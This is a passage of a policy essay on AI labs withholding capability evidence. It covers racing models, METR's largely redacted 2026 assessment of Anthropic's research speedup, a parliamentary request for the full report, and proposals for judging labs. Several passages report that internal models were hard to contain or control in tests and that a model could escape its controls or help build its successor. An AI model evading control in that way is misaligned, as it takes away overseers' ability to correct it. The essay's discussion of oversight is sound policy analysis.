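Germany's wartime nuclear programme better illustrates what rivals may assume about a competitor that tells them nothing. American officials didn't know how far the Germans had got, which was part of the reason they favoured speed over safety. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to take the bomb seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

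### What rivals infer from silence

Silence can make a rival more or less worried, depending on what the rival expects the lab to do with a strong model. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab has built one, and that a lab without one would stay silent 70% of the time.

If the lab loves publicity, it might stay silent about a strong model only 10% of the time. Its silence is then good evidence that it has no strong model, and the rival's estimate of the chance that it has one falls from 20% to about 3%. If the lab is known for hiding its best work and would stay silent 90% of the time, its silence raises the estimate from 20% to about 24%.

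Silence is more alarming when it breaks a habit. Suppose this secretive lab usually releases something every few months even when it has made little progress, so that without a strong model it would stay silent only 30% of the time. If it now misses a release, the rival's estimate of the probability that it has a strong model rises to 43%. The rival may suspect that the lab has found something too valuable or too dangerous to show.

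A cautious company may also act on a possibility it considers unlikely. If being caught unprepared would harm it ten times as much as hurrying for no reason, it should hurry whenever the chance of a hidden lead is above 10%. It would then hurry in response to the secretive lab's silence but not the publicity-loving lab's. This kind of worst-case thinking is sensible, though fear or internal politics could push a company further.

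Silence therefore reassures rivals best when they expect labs to advertise their successes. If people reward labs for provoking little reaction, and labs respond by hiding strong models, rivals will eventually learn that a silent lab may have one. In the earlier worked model of a lab's choice, rivals react only to the capability they can see. That assumption becomes less realistic as hiding becomes more common.

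### Revealing a lead without revealing the method

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates openness about capabilities from openness about science and source code. His main worry about sharing science and code was that it would narrow the gaps between competitors. Suppose a developer needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. With a large lead, it can take the time, but if several competitors have the same algorithms, a less careful one may overtake it.

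In the two-team race with an enmity of 1, leaked know-how can do more damage when the teams know each other's capabilities. When teams with capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4 know both numbers, the stronger one takes full precautions. If it then leaks enough know-how to raise the weaker team to 1.4, and both teams know this, the risk rises from 0% to 60%. If each team knew only its own capability, the stronger one would keep its safety level at 0.9 and still win, so the risk would stay at 10% despite the leak.

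Bostrom thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It would help outsiders forecast and prepare for risks, and a government that wanted to take control of a leading project could see when and where to step in. But he acknowledged that in the model he developed with Armstrong and Shulman, transparency about capabilities makes the race worse on average, even if it reveals nothing about how to build AI.

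He was much more positive about other kinds of openness. He considered sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he expected openness about goals and governance to build trust. A lab that wants to avoid alarming its rivals can therefore keep quiet about a model's capabilities and still publish its safety methods. But the two can be hard to separate, since a safety test for hacking skills also reveals how well a model can hack.

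### When rivals want to slow down together

The case for secrecy is weaker if competitors would all prefer to stop but need to know that the others have stopped too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. News of a stop reaches the other firm after a random delay, so a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. If news travels too slowly, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

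How slowly news must travel to sustain an endless race depends partly on how dangerous racing is. In one of the paper's examples, if the unit of time is a year, the firms discount the future by 10% a year and racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Endless racing can then sustain itself only if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. If the danger were about half as great, the limit would be around five years. So a few months of secrecy wouldn't be enough to sustain endless racing between these firms, and even with slower news there are other equilibria in which both stop.

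That example assumes each firm knows that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that fear their rival will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting to see whether the other kept its word would take too long. If news arrives faster, each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first, and the agreement fails. Once the average delay is below about seven months, it is worth stopping first, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. Partial transparency can therefore be worse than either very little or a lot.

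*Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers firms that can slow down without stopping, so that capability doesn't get ahead of safety research. Suppose safety research advances at half a firm's full speed, and a firm can hide its internal models for six months. By racing in secret, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. The temptation to do so matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, firms race even when they can see all of each other's work. A joint slowdown can hold when the danger is high enough, however long firms can hide their models.

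In intermediate cases, a joint slowdown can survive only if rivals respond to secret racing within a certain time, and that limit depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. With one set of the paper's parameters and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, reducing that risk by a third shortens the limit by about 85%. Firms could avoid the problem by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress and report it before release, because a firm that raced in secret would then expect its rival to respond quickly.

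Uncertainty about who is ahead may make agreements easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, cites earlier work in which a moratorium is stable in more situations when countries are less sure who is leading. This can fit with the results about secret racing, because uncertainty about the lead and uncertainty about compliance matter at different times. Before signing, a country that doesn't know whether it is winning may be more willing to agree, since it can't count on victory. After signing, it needs to know whether the other side is keeping its promise. A lab could in principle keep its exact lead private and still let inspectors confirm that it had slowed down, but the inspectors would have to see the hidden models.

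## What the public and its institutions lose

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, study its records on models it had not released. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders had to take METR's word for the conclusion. People who apply the effect-based criterion would give the same reason for removing the evidence, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic did it to please them.

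### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps researchers build the next one, progress could keep accelerating, and people would have less and less time to check a model before its successor arrived. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely the extreme version of this was. CSET's report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, still called increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" and recommended preparing for it immediately.

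METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor was given the chance.

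METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

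The published evidence came mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which Brinsa explained covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well.

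When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. A reader with only the public figures could reasonably believe either that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled its pace.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that scores from unreleased models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) According to Mowshowitz, the latest internal models also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

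METR also reported a much bigger number but gave it little weight. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Research may not speed up as much, because an engineer who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it, and the result may be useless. An outsider without access to the company's other data would have had trouble telling how little the figure meant.

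### What readers couldn't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

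METR had needed far fewer caveats earlier in the year, when it ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could state that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is probably because evidence that an agent might misbehave doesn't help a rival much, while evidence about why a company's research is speeding up could show a rival how to speed up its own.

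Bot Mutiny reported that the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a lab gets from the same computing power by using better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of this is close to know-how for building more capable models. For example, a rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had just overcome, and how much that had helped, would have a better idea of where to invest.

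Governments need the same information to decide how quickly to prepare rules. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. If that is right, the current pace may soon look slow, and a government that plans to have rules ready by 2030 should hurry. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so officials can't ask a second expert to check it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

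METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These pressures on METR's judgement don't show that it got anything wrong. A second group with the same evidence could check, but METR was not free to share it.

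Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned examination of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders need internal data of this kind to tell whether competition is drawing resources away from alignment research, as Riggs feared after Claude 3.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic's public report on the risks of its models, published in August, covered the period up to July 15. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too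 low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But if the errors were equally likely in either direction, there would be almost an even chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic had reasons to think the chance was somewhat lower, but someone reading only the public version would be unlikely to guess that the chance was substantial.

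The number 2 mattered because Anthropic used a doubling in the pace of AI progress as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February. Its May review found that the company had not adequately supported the report's conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Among other problems, it cited the survey's sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

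After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Three months earlier, readers of the public risk report had seen only that the company was below a factor of 2.

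### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

METR's findings soon reached British politicians. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had just finished an inquiry into AI safety and published its conclusions on November 18. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in Britain's approach, including a lack of statutory powers to get access to models, and discussed independent verification of safety claims and controls on models that companies use internally.

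On November 27, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company a week to supply the complete report or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. White called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White gave this explanation for the redactions as a whole, without addressing them individually. White accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

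Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a committee could still read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

Someone worried about racing might take the phrase about accelerating other developers to mean that Anthropic was showing restraint by keeping dangerous progress from spreading. Byrne took it to mean that the company was protecting its lead. White had given both a commercial reason and a concern about acceleration in the same sentence, and the redactions serve both purposes equally well.

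The request for a confidential copy makes the two reasons easier to separate. Members of Parliament don't build frontier models, so showing them the evidence wouldn't speed up any rival unless somebody leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, because the committee has eleven members and a staff, and a leak could not be undone. But that worry is about how well a committee can keep a secret, which is a narrower objection than one to disclosure in general.

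Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily giving METR access that METR called unprecedented. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic let it publish the most important finding, along with criticism of the company. Anthropic had also chosen to publish, in *When AI builds itself*, previously unreported internal data on how AI was speeding up its work. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose.

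Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, also publicly defended the redactions. Brinsa reported that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the cuts made them harder to check, but argued that other labs could learn from the details how to go faster. That concern is fair for some of the material, but less convincing for facts such as how a company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, because a rival would learn little from them about how to build anything.

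Anthropic came under pressure from Parliament largely because it had given METR access. A lab that gives outsiders no access has no redactions to explain, and its managers could conclude from these letters that openness mostly brings trouble. Critics of the redactions therefore need to be at least as hard on labs that have disclosed less.

### Christiano's argument for sharing capability evidence

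METR had faced the same trade-off three years earlier, when it was ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center. The team tested what language models could do, and some people concerned about AI risk feared that publishing the results would attract investment and speed up progress. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had founded the center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the team should publish more.

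He was mainly discussing language model agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps. He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results, and their findings on agents' strengths and weaknesses. He would even have included small improvements in building agents when the results were hard to explain without them. He thought sharing this information significantly reduced the risks of powerful AI, even if it also increased investment, because people handle a danger better when they understand how close it is.

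Christiano also thought faster progress on agents might do less harm than it seemed. An agent that works through steps in readable language is easier to supervise than a single system whose reasoning nobody can follow. If developers neglect agents for years, easy improvements accumulate, and someone will eventually make them all quickly. Some progress now could therefore mean slower and less surprising progress later. He did not recommend deliberately speeding up agents, and he acknowledged that more investment could leave less time to respond to risks.

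That lost time is the main objection to his argument. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away, and a government will start preparing only when the danger is obvious, in month 18, which leaves it six months. If evaluators publish strong evidence now, extra investment might bring the capability forward to month 22. The government will then have 20 months to prepare if it reads the evidence and starts in month 2. But if it ignores the evidence and waits until month 18, it will have only four months, which is worse than if nothing had been published.

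Christiano's argument therefore depends on whether anyone acts on the evidence and on how much rivals already know. Competing labs run similar experiments and hire one another's staff, so officials will often learn more from a published result than rivals do. This is more likely with a benchmark score than with a detailed account of how a lab overcame a bottleneck.

His point about readable steps may be weaker now than it was in 2023. Labs now train models directly to carry out long tasks, so agents depend less on steps that a person designed. Progress on agents may therefore no longer make AI much easier to supervise. Knowing what AI can do is valuable whether or not that point still holds.

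### What forecasters learned from part of the evidence

The reaction to METR's assessment shows some of the value of even a heavily redacted report. Five days after it came out, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every forecaster in the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

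Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Other evidence was arriving at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of these changes came from METR's assessment. But Mowshowitz also observed that the assessment had led many people to shorten their timelines.

A change of two or three years matters a great deal to anyone making plans. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law might wait if it expects the danger in 2031, but would already be late if it expects the danger in 2028. The new dates may be wrong, since forecasters can overreact to a dramatic report, but the forecasters had evidence they wouldn't otherwise have had.

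Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised. People inside the labs had been warning for some time that progress was very fast, and six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. On this view, METR told careful readers little they didn't already know. But a company has reasons to exaggerate its pace when talking to investors, and to understate it when a high figure would trigger its own safety rules. Outsiders who discounted its claims were sensible, and METR gave them a better reason to believe the claims.

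The situation had been worse with Mythos in April. Anthropic reported a survey in which its staff said the model made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to work out what this meant, but found virtually no public information about how Anthropic had run the survey or how seriously the company took the answer.

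The most demanding interpretation was that AI helped as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The researcher used a rough formula to estimate what that would do to research:

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is how many times faster people work, and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. With L at 4 and no extra computing power, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. The researcher attributed about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

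The researcher thought a fourfold effect was very unlikely and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55. By the same formula, that would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. But if the fourfold figure were true, the researcher tentatively expected to move the middle estimate for an AI that could automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Anthropic's staff could have said much more about what the survey meant, and a few more paragraphs in a system card might have settled a question that could change the forecast by almost three years.

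Outsiders also couldn't tell how Anthropic connected productivity with progress. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood's formula required only about a 5.3-fold gain. The warning threshold was therefore far away by Anthropic's estimate but close by Redwood's. Redwood suggested that Anthropic publish its reasoning or let a third party review it privately.

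METR's later assessment answered part of the question. Mowshowitz noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, well below METR's central estimate. Specialists had been too conservative, and the data that could have corrected their estimates was inside the company.

### Models that stay inside the labs

The gap between the models labs use and the models they sell affects more than forecasts. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use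 only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A model can help build its successor or escape its controls even if no customer has used it. Someone who judges labs by how their rivals react might see only that the labs had released nothing to alarm those rivals.

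Anthropic has disclosed at least one such model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the August risk report described an internal "Model 2" that the company had no plans to sell. METR's assessment used the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa pointed out that such a date lets an analyst put a model on the same timeline as the public ones even if the company never releases it.

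When progress speeds up, outsiders fall further behind even if labs become no more secretive. Suppose a lab always uses a model internally for three months before releasing it. If the lab doubles its pace, the public goes from being three months of progress behind to six, measured at the old pace. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quoted, added that AI companies can also run their models with vastly more computing power than ordinary users, which widens the gap in what they can accomplish.

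Officials don't necessarily get to see beyond the public models either. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month, and that OpenAI might also withhold a new model from Britain's AI Security Institute.

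By the end of November, Anthropic had apparently decided to pause the release of its next frontier model. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked the Foreign Office whether it had discussed this decision with the United States. The minister, Chris Elmore, replied on December 3 in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026) that Britain talked regularly with the United States about AI, but he did not say whether those talks had covered the pause. He added that the institute continued to test the world's most capable models "prior to their deployment".

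That reassurance is hard to reconcile with the September reports, although the companies may have resumed cooperation since. White's letter described continuing work with the institute on the safety and security of Anthropic's models. The promise also has a gap, because a company that never releases a model may never reach the point at which testers expect to see it. Pausing a release doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model, so a pause could reduce the danger from public use while leaving officials less informed about the danger from use inside the company.

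### The case for letting society adapt

OpenAI has long argued that the public needs to encounter powerful AI in stages. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that the company wanted to release successively more powerful systems on the way to AGI, its term for AI that is generally smarter than humans. He argued that this would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write regulations. They could also decide what they wanted while the stakes were still relatively low.

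This argument requires more of labs than Christiano's does. A government can read a benchmark score without access to the model, but a school finds out how pupils will use a chatbot only once they have it. A test can show that a model writes good essays, but not which homework teachers will abandon or whether employers will trust a job applicant's writing sample. Institutions learn such things by dealing with the product, so they learn them later if a lab keeps its best models to itself.

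The main objection is that each release can also provoke a rival to respond. ChatGPT gave schools and lawmakers their first real experience of a capable chatbot, but it also set off the rush at Google. Altman's essay acknowledged that releases might accelerate an unsafe race, and listed this among the reasons OpenAI might one day change its approach.

Gradual release also works only if society has time to adapt between the steps. Few schools or legislatures can revise their rules as often as labs now release flagship models. And the steps are small only if labs release models soon after building them. If a lab keeps several generations of models internal and then releases the latest, the public experiences one big jump, even though the lab's staff experienced a gradual change.

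Surveys offer some support for the idea that people pay attention to what they can see. *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reported that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% the previous December, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and 37% in 2021. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33% between December and August.

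ChatGPT may not account for all of the rise in concern. In the same months, OpenAI launched GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed public letters warning about AI. Concern also stopped growing despite dozens of further releases, with Pew finding about half of Americans more concerned than excited in both 2024 and 2025. The first product people could easily try may have changed opinions in a way that later, much stronger ones did not. No survey seems to have compared a quiet release with a heavily publicized one, so the effect of publicity on opinion is as uncertain as its effect on rivals.

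Politicians seem to react to products too. When Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He could give this demonstration because OpenAI had put its chatbot on a public website.

The British committee acted without a new product to try. Byrne asked for METR's evidence 22 days after the assessment came out, though the evidence concerned models that neither he nor his constituents could use. Published capability evidence can therefore get officials' attention even when a lab keeps the model private. But Byrne knew what to ask for only because METR had been free to disclose that Anthropic had removed something.

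## Ways of judging labs that do not reward silence

Judges could also change what they give credit for, so that labs gain less by withholding evidence. The effect-based criterion rewards concealment because rivals respond to what they perceive, hiding is easier than building less, labs care about the judgement, and judges can't see what labs hide. Each change below addresses one of these conditions. None is meant to make labs care less about the judgement, since a lab that didn't care would ignore a good test too.

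### Judging a model as if everyone knew about it

A judge can estimate how much rivals would speed up if they knew exactly what a lab's model could do. Suppose a lab secretly sells a very strong model to a dozen customers, and its rivals would have launched their own models three months earlier had they known. The judge counts all three months against the lab, even though no rival has reacted. The lab can't improve its record by staying silent, because the judgment doesn't depend on what rivals actually know.

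In the earlier worked model, a penalty of 8 on rivals' actual reaction led the lab to build a model with a capability of 1.84 and show only a fifth of it. If judges instead apply the same penalty to the reaction rivals would have if they knew the model's full capability, hiding capability doesn't reduce the penalty, and the lab gets less attention. The lab then shows everything and builds a model with a capability of 1.2.

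Penalising capability directly would give the same result, because the worked model assumes that rivals react in proportion to the capability they know about. Real rivals also react to how many people will want a product. ChatGPT was a modest technical step, but a judge who had foreseen its popularity would have expected a big reaction.

The repair makes the immediate race worse. Rivals' actual reaction rises from 0.37 to 1.2, because they can now see the whole model. Someone who cares only about keeping rivals calm would prefer the original test.

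It also fails if judges can't find out what the model can do, because they will then estimate the reaction only to the part they can see, and the lab will again gain by hiding the rest. But discovery doesn't have to be certain. Suppose an inspector has some chance of discovering the model's full capability and telling the judges but not the public. For each unit of capability it hides, the lab loses 4 in attention and avoids a penalty of 8 if the inspector misses it, so it stops hiding once the chance of discovery is above one half. At a one-in-four chance it still hides, but builds a model with a capability of only 1.52. A leak would have to be twice as likely to limit capability to that level, because it also gives the lab the publicity it had given up.

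Even with the right capability figure, the judge still has to guess what rivals would have done had they known about the model. Nobody can check that guess, because the rivals never found out. Forecasters could practise on heavily publicized launches, where rivals knew nearly everything, but they still wouldn't know the schedules rivals had before the launch.

### Counting models that only staff can use

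A judge can date a model from when the lab's staff begin using it. Anthropic's Mythos model would then date from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its announcement. If Anthropic had never announced Mythos, a judge who looked only at releases would not have counted it.

Counting internal use removes the easiest way for a lab to hide, which is to keep a model private and use it for research. But rivals may not react to a model they have never heard of, so the judge needs a different measure of harm. The obvious one is how much the model speeds up the lab's own work, because a lab that doubles its pace this year will be a more frightening competitor next year, even if its rivals don't know about the model today.

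Labs could get around the rule by exploiting how it defines "use". If the clock starts when most employees have access, a lab can avoid starting it by giving the model only to its forty best researchers, or by letting the model run experiments with hardly any people involved. A rule based on the computing power a model uses for research would be harder to get around, but outsiders would need the lab's records to measure it.

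A way of judging labs can also count internal use too heavily. Anthropic kept its first Claude model for safety research in 2022. If that had counted against the company as much as a public launch, it would have had no reputational reason to give up the revenue from launching. Internal use should therefore count against a lab, but less than a release of the same model.

### Giving credit only for restraint that the lab discloses

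The effect-based criterion gives a lab credit for whatever its rivals don't see. In the worked model, a penalty of 8 on rivals' reaction is equivalent to subtracting 8 for every unit of capability the lab builds and adding back 8 for every unit it hides from rivals. Judges could add back the 8 only for hidden capability that the lab discloses to them, so that it could still keep work from its rivals but would get no credit for hiding it from its judges.

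If the lab has to disclose publicly, rivals find out too, so there is nothing left to refund. The lab then shows everything and builds a model with a capability of 1.2, as it does when judges assume full knowledge. If it can disclose to the judges in confidence, the result depends on the size of the refund.

| Rule | Share that rivals see | Capability | Rivals' reaction | Total for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
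| Penalty of 8 on the actual reaction | 20% | 1.84 | 0.37 | 8.5 |
| Penalty of 8 on the reaction to full knowledge | 100% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Charge of 8, refund of 8 if disclosed in confidence | 20% | 1.84 | 0.37 | 8.5 |
| Charge of 8, refund of 6 if disclosed in confidence | 20% | 1.52 | 0.30 | 5.8 |
| Charge of 8, refund just above 4 if disclosed in confidence | 20% | 1.2 | 0.24 | 3.6 |

With a full refund, the lab does what it did before, but the judges now know about it. A smaller refund works better. The lab still prefers to stay quiet as long as the refund is above 4, the value of attention in the example, but it now faces a net charge for every unit it builds, so it builds less. A refund just above 4 produces the weakest model and the smallest reaction from rivals in the table.

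These figures assume that the lab discloses everything. A lab that admits to a hidden model may have a better one it doesn't mention. If it discloses nothing, the judges have to guess what it has built, and if they guess too low, the lab again benefits from its silence.

A lab could also get credit for holding back a model it never meant to sell, much as a landowner might be paid for sparing trees nobody planned to cut down. Keeping a model like Anthropic's internal "Model 2" off the market may be sensible, but people judging the lab shouldn't count it as a sacrifice without some sign that the company gave something up.

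Announcing restraint can also advertise a model. When Anthropic explained why it was restricting Mythos, it told rivals how strong the model was. Delaying the disclosure would reduce this problem. Anthropic didn't explain its 2022 decision about Claude until 2023, and people judging the lab could have withheld credit until then. But a delay also gives officials less time to prepare.

### Publishing results without the recipe

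Labs could publish capability evidence, such as test scores and the pace of improvement, and keep back the know-how behind it. Judges could then see what a lab has built. Rivals would see the same evidence, so a lab that still faced a penalty for alarming them would have a reason not to publish. Publishing the evidence therefore works best if judges also stop giving labs credit when rivals don't know what they have built.

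Even a bare figure can be useful to outsiders. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa needed no details about how Anthropic trains its models to argue, in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

A lab can give away a method just by showing that something works, as OpenAI did with its text-insertion model, which an outside researcher worked out how to copy. A lab could test for this before publishing by asking capable outside engineers which experiments they would run to match the result, then showing them the draft and asking again. If their plans barely change, the draft contains little know-how. If several of them switch to the lab's method, the lab should publish a vaguer figure or wait.

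The share of computing power that a lab spends on safety would almost certainly pass such a test. Forecasts, which Anthropic also removed from METR's assessment, are harder to judge. A rival can't learn how to raise a benchmark score from a forecast that it will jump by spring, but the forecast may well frighten the rival into hurrying.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could accelerate other developers. That could mean teaching rivals how to do something or scaring them into moving faster. Protecting know-how addresses only the teaching. If labs may also withhold whatever would scare a rival, they can withhold nearly any impressive result, and the public will again be left uninformed.

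### Telling someone in confidence

A lab can show hidden models to people who don't compete with it. Of the five repairs, only this one informs a judge without informing rivals, and the refunds in the worked model depend on it. The British committee that asked Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's report was proposing such an arrangement.

For a 2025 review of a risk report, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence in the form of existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The internal documents are probably the most reliable, because staff wrote them before they knew an outsider would read them. The written answers and interviews depend on METR asking the right questions.

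Most people who apply the effect-based criterion won't attend a lab's confidential briefings. A recruit choosing between job offers, or a funder deciding whether to invest, learns nothing from such a briefing unless the person briefed can publish a conclusion. Even a short conclusion would help, such as "the lab has an unreleased model well ahead of its public ones". But it might also alarm rivals, so a lab will want to control the wording.

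A lab can also use confidential disclosure as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. It could brief three officials who cannot delay a model and have no staff to check what they hear, then tell everyone else that it has informed the government. A briefing is worth more if the listener can demand further evidence, act on it, and tell the public when the lab refuses to provide it.

### What existing rules require

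Several laws and agreements already make labs disclose something, but most of the information about unreleased models goes to a small audience.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who learns about unreleased models | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A state emergency office, through summaries of risk assessments | How the lab says it manages risk, with redactions |
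| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | State officials, mainly after a serious incident | Much the same as in California, in more detail |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, but voluntary to sign | The European Commission's AI Office, mostly about models on their way to market | Summaries, where the lab considers them necessary |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | The lab's own board and an outside auditor | Nothing the lab has to publish |
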